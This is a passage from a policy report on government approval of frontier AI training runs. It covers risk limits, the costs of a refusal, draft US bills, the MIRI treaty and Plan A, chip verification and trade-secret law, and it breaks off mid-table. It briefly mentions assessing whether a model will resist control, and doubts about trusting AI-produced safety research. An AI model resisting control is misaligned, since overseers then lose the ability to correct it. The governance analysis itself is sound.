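Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, almost 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. The group accepts this comparison but warns that companies may find it extremely difficult to reduce the risk even to 1% during very rapid progress.

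The hypothetical 90-day run would have a risk allowance of about 3%. Under the proposal, several independent assessors would each estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average, using the same weights for every company. If three equally weighted assessors estimated 1%, 2% and 9%, the average would be 4% and the run would fail because of the 9% estimate. A numerical limit makes this disagreement visible but does not make the estimates more accurate, and there would be no record of past catastrophes to show which assessor was right.

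### Evidence before the model exists

Several of these standards are difficult to apply to a planned training run, because no one can test a model before training it. ARI wants standards based on capabilities that models actually have, not "hypothetical or supposed capabilities". A regulator that applied this strictly would have little basis for refusing a run that had not started.

Evidence about precautions can exist much earlier. An assessor can attack the system that protects the model weights, check who has authority to stop the run, and examine how staff would monitor the model. Anthropic postponed its next run partly to secure the weights, so at least one company thinks these questions are worth settling before training starts.

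Capability is harder to judge in advance. The developer has test results for its previous model, and Forethought's threshold could be applied to how much that model already speeds up research. The developer's scaling experiments also provide forecasts a few weeks before training, but these may miss an ability that appears only at a larger scale.

A regulator could deal with this by approving a run in stages. The invented developer might get permission for the first 10²⁶ FLOP, which it would use in 29 days. Evaluators would then test the partly trained model, and the developer would continue if the scores were close to its forecast and its safeguards were adequate for a model with those scores. The regulator would then have evidence from the model itself with two-thirds of the computation still to come. The evaluators would need to be embedded with the developer and able to test quickly, because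 each day of waiting would take 2.4 million chip-hours away from the run.

### When a refusal would come

The hypothetical developer signed its contract 12 to 18 months before September. In this example, it pays $2 per chip-hour, or $432 million for the 90 days, and gives notice on the day of the refusal if its contract allows.

| Date of refusal | Stage of the run | Chip-hours not yet used | Still to pay with no exit | Still to pay with 90 days' notice |
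|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Early design | 216 million | $432 million | Nothing |
| 18 August | Developer commits the chips | 216 million | $432 million | $365 million |
| 30 September | Run passes 10²⁶ FLOP | 146 million | $293 million | $293 million |
| 30 November | Training ends | None | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer that can cancel on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic can under its xAI contract, would therefore avoid the whole cost only if the regulator's refusal came by 3 June. At that point the developer would have little evidence to show the regulator. By 18 August it would have much better evidence, but giving notice then would save only about $67 million. Most of Anthropic's large contracts don't include such an exit.

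The developer might not lose all of this money. It could use the chips to serve customers instead, which might suit a company as short of capacity as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026. It could also negotiate a clause that cancels the contract if the government blocks the training run, although the cloud provider would probably charge for that risk.

Temporary orders would cost less. An emergency order under ARI's proposal that lapsed after 72 hours would interrupt 7.2 million chip-hours, worth about $14 million at the assumed price. An 18-day stop, the length of the June restrictions, would cost about $86 million. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the chips might never sit idle, because a judge would intervene only when the developer wanted to use the finished model. The developer would then risk losing the value of the model, which could be much greater than the cost of the chips.

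### Regulatory capture and delay

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August he called a plan for testing and approving models before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products and that China would win in the meantime.

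Supporters reply that the rules would cover only a few rich companies. Anthropic's June policy framework, the basis for its draft bill, would apply to developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hot Air reports the complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the compute threshold at only 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% of what today's leading models use. The low threshold would matter less if the bill also kept the financial tests.

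Exempting small companies does not fully answer Sacks's objection, because incumbents could still influence what a new competitor has to prove once it grows. They might do this through the choice of evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. ARI would pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's income could come from one developer, and restrict staff from moving between evaluators and developers. Under its plan, the government would do all the examinations at first and always keep a share of them.

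The complaint about queues applies mainly to pre-approval, since developers wouldn't have to wait for permission under an emergency power. The queue might also be short, with only a handful of developers covered. Even so, a 30-day delay would affect 72 million chip-hours on the hypothetical cluster, so a fair approval law would need a deadline for the agency and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it.

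### Requirements that developers cannot know

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objects that a developer may have no way of knowing what the government requires. The June restrictions strongly support this objection. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to start with public rulemaking on 180-day schedules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. ARI would have the regulator publish standards and revise them on a fixed cycle.

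Published rules would not remove all the uncertainty. A developer can know in advance what kind of attacker it must protect its weights against, but it will find it much harder to predict how much evidence will persuade an assessor that a new model will not resist control, because researchers disagree about how much is enough. A regulator could at least publish its reasons for each decision, with sensitive details removed, so that later applicants could see what evidence had been sufficient.

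### Political misuse

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that the people assessing safety cases could be biased, which would be hard to prove. It is plausible that officials would misuse such powers, since defense officials had already threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over its terms of service.

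Anthropic's draft guards against misuse of the power to block by requiring a judge's approval. Cimino compared this to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. thezvi objected that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, and that the government should stop a model first and argue about it later. In the same post, thezvi noted that workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the company, so going to court need not be slow.

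ARI's procedure is a reasonable compromise between the two. An official could act immediately but would have to defend the decision in court within days, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An official could still do damage by timing an order to coincide with a share offering or a competitor's launch.

### Constitutional and statutory limits

The First Amendment may limit any licence that affects what an AI system can output. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international system could let foreign officials restrict speech in the United States. American courts have occasionally treated software as expression. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court struck down export licensing of encryption source code for this reason, though it later withdrew the opinion.

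A training run is less obviously speech. Before training ends there may be no message for anyone to receive, and the government could present its rule as one about operating dangerous equipment. A refusal to allow training might therefore be easier to defend than a ban on release. If a court did treat training as expression, the approval procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. ARI's 72-hour limit follows much the same pattern. A pre-approval system that set no deadline for the agency would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

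The government also needs a statute that gives it the power to block training. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A reader disputed this in a comment on the project's blog, saying that no existing law mentions training runs or shares of compute. The reader thought officials would have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and noted that the Supreme Court had read the emergency powers narrowly in a 6–3 ruling on tariffs. An explicit law such as the FRONTIER Act would largely solve this problem, but not the one about speech.

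### Research during a refusal

Researchers can keep improving their methods after the government refuses a run, so Lifland's warning about a later burst of progress applies to every proposal that blocks only training. The hypothetical developer could use the 216 million chip-hours from the refused run for experiments. If those experiments cut the compute needed for the planned model to less than a third, the developer could train it with under 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

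Amodei's waiting period would slow some of this research because the newest models could not help with it immediately, but people could still work with older models. A regulator could also cap research compute while a refusal was in force, or require a fresh assessment of any later run likely to match the refused model's capabilities, whatever its compute. Both measures would require auditors inside the company, because its chip purchases would look the same whether it was planning experiments or obeying the refusal and serving customers.

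## Draft treaties that require declared data centres and permitted training

A US law could stop a training run in Texas, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from carrying on with a similar one. Two proposals would bind both the United States and China, and through them most other countries. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario better known as Plan A, both countries keep developing AI, but slowly and in view of each other.

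The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require notification of chip clusters and approval of chip transfers and medium-sized training runs, and it would ban larger runs. They accept that the political will for it does not exist. Plan A relies on licensed data centres and a shared ceiling on capability. Only Plan A has an allocation rule. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its near-term measures include limits on how companies divide their compute, such as 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development.

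### Training limits and the 16-chip rule

The last column shows how soon the invented cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips would reach each limit at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty | Invented cluster gets there after |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report and written approval | 4 minutes |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban | 42 minutes |
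| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 7 hours |

The planned run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 310 times the highest limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025, though by less. They set the limit low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. It would count operations either in the format used or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever gives the higher total. This settles a question that the US reporting plan left open.

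Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at 50% utilisation in the 8-bit format, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

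Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, including the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and would update the register every 90 days. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic because, in the forecast in an appendix to the same paper, authorities find clusters of 100 chips by about day 100 but those near the 16-chip limit only in the second year.

A country must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. For chips arriving on 1 September, notice would be due by 18 August. Of the AI proposals, this rule comes closest to requiring approval of a reservation, but it applies only if chips physically move. Neither a cloud contract for installed chips nor an internal allocation would trigger it. The body would normally approve sales between member countries, so the hypothetical developer's main obstacle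 is the limit on training.

### Approval of a permitted run

Suppose the developer settles for a model of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy its cluster for about six hours. The procedure would be:

1. The government reports the run to the technical body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The body's staff examine this material under supervision, and the facility logs what they open. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.
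3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
4. Both must approve in writing before training starts. Either can refuse or demand changes.
5. During training, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, and can order a pause if its abilities or behaviour are worrying.

The EU, by contrast, asks for a compute figure and a short explanation of it. Even so, the treaty would not require the developer to say why it wants the model. It also gives the inspectors no standard for refusing a run that uses approved techniques, and no deadline, so the review could easily take longer than the training.

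### Disputes between the two governments

The technical body answers to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. A country that suspects another of cheating notifies that country, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also approve a challenge inspection, for which the host country must open the site within 24 hours.

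Suppose the invented cluster is in China and starts an undeclared run on 1 September, and the United States complains the same day. If China takes its full five days and the council then acts at once, inspectors get in on about 7 September. By then the run has used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 21 times the limit.

China would also have to vote for the inspection of its own site. A separate version of the training rules, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, lets two-thirds of the council approve exceptions to the training limits, but this helps only if the council has more than two members. The draft's real safeguard is that countries can act outside the council. Both would keep using their own intelligence services, and any member could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A country that fails to persuade the council would therefore still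 have a very dangerous way to stop the run.

### Plan A's openness about research

Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when the models roughly match the best human experts, and use those models to work on AI safety.

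Companies would publish their training code and algorithms while keeping model weights and some data secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that a regulator working alone would struggle to find enough experts to write detailed safety rules, and would make better decisions if outside experts could examine the systems. Openness should also weaken the commercial motive for making models more capable, because competitors could copy any advance.

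Openness could also help a secret project. The essay estimates that the project could use 38% of all progress under full openness, against 7% if auditors worked in isolation and told the outside world almost nothing. But full openness would give the public about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, and the isolated system would give them practically none. These figures are one author's guesses, but they illustrate the tradeoff between informing the public and helping a secret project.

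Plan A also lets the stock of chips grow. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought warns that if the deal failed, the extra chips could cause a sudden burst of AI progress that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. To reduce this danger, the plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them and the owner would destroy them rather than lose them. According to Forethought, American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running.

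### Deciding what to allow

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A makes compute visible without saying how the American and Chinese governments would decide which uses to permit. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The essay argues that countries sign agreements to limit this kind of bargaining, and that neither government would want to make its economy vulnerable to the other without first knowing how they would settle disagreements.

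A Plan A author answered in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The author argued that openness combined with the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to muddle through case by case. *Five counterintuitive insights* adds that national regulators could read each other's rules and negotiate until the rules matched.

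That explains how governments might reach agreement but not what happens if they don't. The treaty does cover this case, by forbidding a training run if the two inspectors disagree. This rule suits people who want very little training, but Plan A depends on a great deal of training, which a veto over every run could halt. The critic also doubts that the threat of destruction would work as it does with nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a training run was dangerous.

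According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. This would postpone the problem of making decisions jointly, and the American rules might give the two countries something specific to negotiate over.

### Finding undeclared chips

Like a company auditor, a treaty verifier has to establish whether declared chips are being used as their owner claims and whether there are undeclared chips. But the verifier may not be able to count on the government's help, as a company auditor usually can, because the government may be the one hiding the chips.

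Scher and colleagues rated how useful different methods would be to foreign verifiers. The times assume 50% utilisation in the 8-bit format.

| Size of hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite images | Inspections | Sales and supply records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
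| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | No use | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

The hypothetical cluster would be hard to hide because it needs about 125 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines, substations and waste heat. A cluster of 1,000 chips is much less conspicuous and could still break the ban in under two weeks. Inspectors can confirm what is in a building once they suspect it, but they would depend on sales records and informants to find smaller sites.

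Chip counts are more reliable for new chips than for those already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Plan A's 98.5% also leaves 1.5% missing, which is more than the invented cluster if the world has over 6.7 million H100-equivalents. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a lower estimate, that a competent secret Chinese project could divert 0.5% of world compute. The same percentage would amount to more hidden chips every year as the total grew.

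### Checking declared chips without reading everything

An inspector can see that a chip is switched off, but not what a running chip is computing. Power readings and network traffic give clues. The data being processed would be better evidence, but companies and armies do not want foreigners to read it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to record hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the contents. An auditor could later pick some of these hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data for compliance. The operator could not substitute other data, because its hashes would not match the recorded ones.

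The auditor needs only a small sample. If it checks 1% of the records at random and the operator has falsified 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, traffic records could show that a site runs only approved models, conducts no unreported training, does not use the models for banned purposes and gives evaluators the real model. These records would not help with a site the verifier does not know about.

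How much detail the verifier needs depends on the rule. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from a scientific advisory board, judged that outsiders could already check, or would soon be able to check, the amount and location of compute and how it is divided between training and serving users. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals cannot rule out covert development. This is surely right for the draft treaty, because a forbidden run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 0.3% of the hypothetical cluster's capacity over 90 days, and a total with a 1% error would not reveal it.

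### Readiness in 2026

Governments could use existing methods to start counting chips, watching large sites and posting inspectors, but the confidential checks are not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that these checks could work within a few years, given serious effort, special hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. *Introducing Plan A* gives a timeline of one to two years for the monitoring equipment.

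Progress so far makes the shorter estimate look optimistic. *Fides*, an open-source test project, reports that the hardware firm Amodo Design counted only four of the 17 necessary engineering tasks as active. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported that participants at a Berkeley workshop had mostly agreed on a minimum workable system but were still finalising papers on its design. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for preventing training while still allowing a model to be used would probably be ineffective. They limit communication between servers, but reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, needs relatively little communication.

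If the technical body cannot verify what chips are doing, the treaty requires their owner to switch them off. If the treaty took effect now, the hypothetical developer might therefore have to leave 100,000 chips idle, even if it only wanted to use them to serve an old model to customers.

### Training spread over many sites

All of this is easier if large training runs need large sites, but developers can also train one model across several data centres, or across many small groups of chips that exchange results less often. To stay within the draft treaty's size limit at each site, the hypothetical developer would need 6,250 sites with 16 chips each. The draft would still count the sites as one cluster because they work on a job together, but satellites would not detect them.

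Decentralised training of leading models remains a distant prospect. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and estimates that a leading run on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. But the treaty's limits are far below the scale of leading models. A run 0.1% the size of the hypothetical run would use 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban but 31 times the level at which a developer needs approval. Small groups of chips could therefore break the approval rule long before they could produce a leading model.

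Scher and colleagues would restrict research into decentralised training for this reason. For declared sites, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests the milder option of requiring each data centre's operator to be able to explain all traffic in and out, and checking randomly chosen links. That could make training across several large sites verifiable, but it does not cover undeclared sites.

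### Lost benefits and leaked secrets

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, cost companies and investors money, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and because they think that AI without a treaty would concentrate power even more. They also think waiting would make matters worse, because chips would spread and governments would have to control the use of dangerous models as well as their training.

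They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but their limits would not last without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the invented run within the 10²⁴ limit after:

ln(310) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.2 years

*Five counterintuitive insights* argues against a long halt because agreements decay, citing an estimate of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were the same every decade, a 30-year halt would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving. The estimate also counts against Plan A. The essay gives a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, but that figure assumes good execution, which may fail about half the time.

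The two groups differ most over whether AI as capable as top human experts could safely help solve the remaining safety problems. If it could, the treaty would forbid the most useful tool for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control such systems or trust their research.

Both plans would expose trade secrets. Under the treaty, Chinese inspectors would check an American company's training code. The technical body must protect commercial secrets, but it must also pass everything it learns to both governments without filtering. The list of approved techniques limits the exposure, because a permitted run could not contain a secret new method, though the training data would still be valuable. Plan A deliberately gives up the secrecy of methods. It predicts that companies will resist and perhaps claim compensation, and it proposes subsidies for safety research because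 a company could no longer keep the benefits to itself.

Users would also lose some privacy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that Plan A would initially reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that guarantee not to keep users' conversations, so the invented cluster alone would fill the allowance. The Plan A author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share. But auditors can check less afterwards when providers keep fewer conversations.

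## Commercial secrecy in law and in practice

The draft treaty would let Chinese inspectors read an American company's training code. Most supervising bodies would ask for much less, but even the dates and chip count of one reservation can help a competitor. How far a company can fairly object depends on which facts the supervising body wants, who else sees them and when.

### What a rival could learn from a reservation

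Suppose a rival learns that the invented developer will spend 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one model between 1 September and 30 November. The rival can expect a release in the following months and bring its own launch forward. It can also estimate the model's size by rearranging the second formula for training compute:

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

If the rival assumes 20 to 100 training tokens per parameter, it estimates that the model has between 0.7 and 1.6 trillion active parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, it would estimate that the chip time cost about $432 million. The table roughly ranks what a reservation can reveal.

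| Fact | What a rival gains | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power supply | A rough chip count, which satellite images may already give | Low |
| Developer's total capacity | An upper limit on its next model | Low to moderate |
| Dates of the training run | The likely release window | High until release |
| Planned FLOP | Approximate size, cost and capability of the model | High until release |
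| Chips assigned to each project | The developer's research priorities | High |
| Price per chip-hour and exit terms | A stronger position in talks with the same supplier | High until the contract ends |
| Architecture, data recipe and scaling results | Methods to copy | Highest |

A supervising body mostly needs the chip count, the dates and the planned FLOP, and rarely needs the prices. The dates and FLOP are much less useful to a rival once the model is released.

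### What developers could share before training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to be open about how they manage risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists eight items that this promise could cover before a training run. Sharing them would be a form of notification.

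Belfield says the names and resources of the evaluators can be public, because companies publish such details after training anyway. He says the public needs only an assurance that security measures are sufficient, since the details would help attackers. He wants monitoring plans shared with care, and for the other five items he says that costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another". The last two columns below show one possible division.

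| Item | Likely objection | Public before training | Government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Rivals learn when to expect a release | The half-year in which training should end | Exact dates |
| Expected compute | It hints at performance and cost | Whether the run will pass a legal threshold | The estimate in FLOP |
| Training data | Rivals learn of valuable datasets, and copyright owners may find evidence for lawsuits | A general description, including any biological sequence data | Detailed contents and protection against tampering |
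| Expected capability and risk | It hints at performance | Whether the developer expects to reach a risk threshold | The forecast and its basis |
| Monitoring during training | Details may expose weak points | An outline | Methods and warning levels |
| Cluster site, owner, energy source and size | It hints at costs and may attract attackers | Owner, site and energy source | Which cluster will host the run |
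| Security measures | Details help attackers | A statement that they meet the company's commitments | The measures themselves |
| Evaluators | Little | Names, resources and time available | Nothing further |

Belfield points out that the dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability should all fit together, so a reader who has all four can check them against each other. A drawback of this division is that only the government could do so.

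He also argues that hiding the site of a very large cluster will become pointless. Like Erben and colleagues, he thinks such clusters are mainly useful for training, so outsiders will guess the purpose of a one-gigawatt site. The invented cluster needs about an eighth of that power, so its purpose would be less obvious.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The main American test of how far an AI company can use secrecy to resist disclosure is about training data. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets online. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are and whether the developer bought or licensed them.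 The law gives California no power to refuse a training run.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI posted summaries too.

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it. California's test is similar. The exit terms in a confidential contract would probably qualify, but a chip count that anyone can estimate from satellite images probably would not.

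Specific instructions qualify as trade secrets more easily than general descriptions because a competitor can copy them. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new rule of thumb for filtering its data. The company can disclose that it filters the data without revealing the rule. To win its challenge, xAI has to show that even a high-level summary would expose a real secret, and Hattingh doubts that it can.

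The company made two arguments under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. It argued first that AB 2013 seizes its secrets outright, though Hattingh knew of no case in which that argument had succeeded for trade secrets. It also argued that the law interferes with the secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Courts decide the second question by considering the economic damage, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

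On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found xAI's trade-secret claims too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret.

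xAI came closer with its free speech argument. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, which was not enough to suspend the law. He thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less than other speech, because it helps customers choose between AI products. He also rejected xAI's complaint that "dataset" was too vague a term, noting that the company used the word throughout its own lawsuit.

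xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate reporting, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

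### From training data to compute figures

The drug price decision is more relevant to compute notices than AB 2013 is, because it concerns reports to an agency. An Oregon law makes drug companies report large price increases to the state, which publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025).

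The judges disagreed about Oregon's requirement that a company describe the factors behind a price increase. Judge Carlos Bea would have struck that requirement down as compelled speech, although he accepted the duties to report prices and sales revenue. If other judges share his view, a supervising body could safely ask how many chips a developer has reserved but might be sued for asking why.

Risk forecasts may be just as vulnerable. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied its strictest test to a law that made online companies assess their services' risks to children, even though the reports were confidential. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but paused reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.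 It also paused reports on indirect emissions, so duties to report quantities are not always spared. Still, a developer would find it harder to challenge a duty to report FLOP than a duty to predict how dangerous its model will be.

Bernal's reasoning on commercial speech applies less well to a compute notice, because AB 2013 covers products that people can already use, and nobody can buy a model before it is trained. A court might compare the notice with the routine reports that companies send to agencies. Koh cites a case in which another appeals court let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demand quarterly reports of investment managers' holdings, and a quarterly report of clusters would be much like those.

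xAI's problem of vagueness would also largely disappear, to the developer's advantage. The invented developer could point to one number, 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and show the court what a rival could calculate from it. That makes a strong case against publishing the number before release. It is a much weaker case against giving it to an agency that keeps it confidential, because the information then remains secret from competitors.

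An agency that promises confidentiality may find it costly to change its mind. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that a company had given the government under three versions of a law:

| Data submitted | What the law said about disclosure | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | The government would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
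| After 1978 | The government could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

A supervising body that wants to publish compute figures later should say so before it collects them. The Defense Production Act promises confidentiality, so a US agency that collected figures under it and then published them would risk having to pay compensation. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act also promises confidentiality.

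Even clear advance notice of disclosure might not resolve the question for compute. Monsanto accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell pesticides, and Koh treated access to Oregon's drug market as a similar benefit. A developer that trains a model only for its own use gets no such permission in return. AI also lacks the long history of regulation that lowered drug companies' expectations of secrecy.

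The Supreme Court may change these rules. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, asked it to review the Oregon decision, and in June 2026 the justices requested the federal government's opinion (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). Koh rejected only a challenge to every possible use of the power to publish, so a company may still be able to bring a claim over one particular disclosure. PhRMA's petition (2026) therefore overstates the decision's effect when it argues that drug companies can never claim compensation for published secrets.

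### Redacted contracts in securities filings

US securities rules already make some compute contracts public, because a company that sells shares to the public must file its material contracts. The company may redact terms that are not material to investors and that it normally keeps private, but it must mark each redaction. SEC staff can ask for the full text and challenge the redactions. Like Anthropic's prospectus, the filing is only a notification to investors.

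CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, filed its main agreement with OpenAI under these rules before its share offering in March 2025, with some terms missing. It told investors that OpenAI had committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, or about 49,400 hours. If OpenAI used the same number of chips throughout and paid between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour, the money would buy:

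$11.9 billion ÷ ($3 × 49,400) ≈ 80,000 chips

$11.9 billion ÷ ($1.50 × 49,400) ≈ 161,000 chips

A rival can therefore estimate the scale of the reservation to within a factor of two without seeing the redacted terms. The same calculation works in reverse. If a regulator published a count of 120,000 chips, anyone could calculate a price of about $2 per chip-hour, the kind of figure that redaction protects. An agency should check what is already public before deciding that it is harmless to publish another number.

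The redaction test also works better for investors than for safety regulators. The number of chips in one connected cluster may be immaterial to CoreWeave's shareholders, who care about revenue, but it is the best sign of a large training run. OpenAI's reservation became public because CoreWeave, its supplier, wanted to sell shares and had to file the contract. The rules cover only contracts, so a company that allocates its own chips internally has nothing to file.

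### Publication terms for embedded evaluators

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company. These arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators cannot stop a training run or change how the company divides its compute.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, whose six-person team will stay at OpenAI for four months.

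| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
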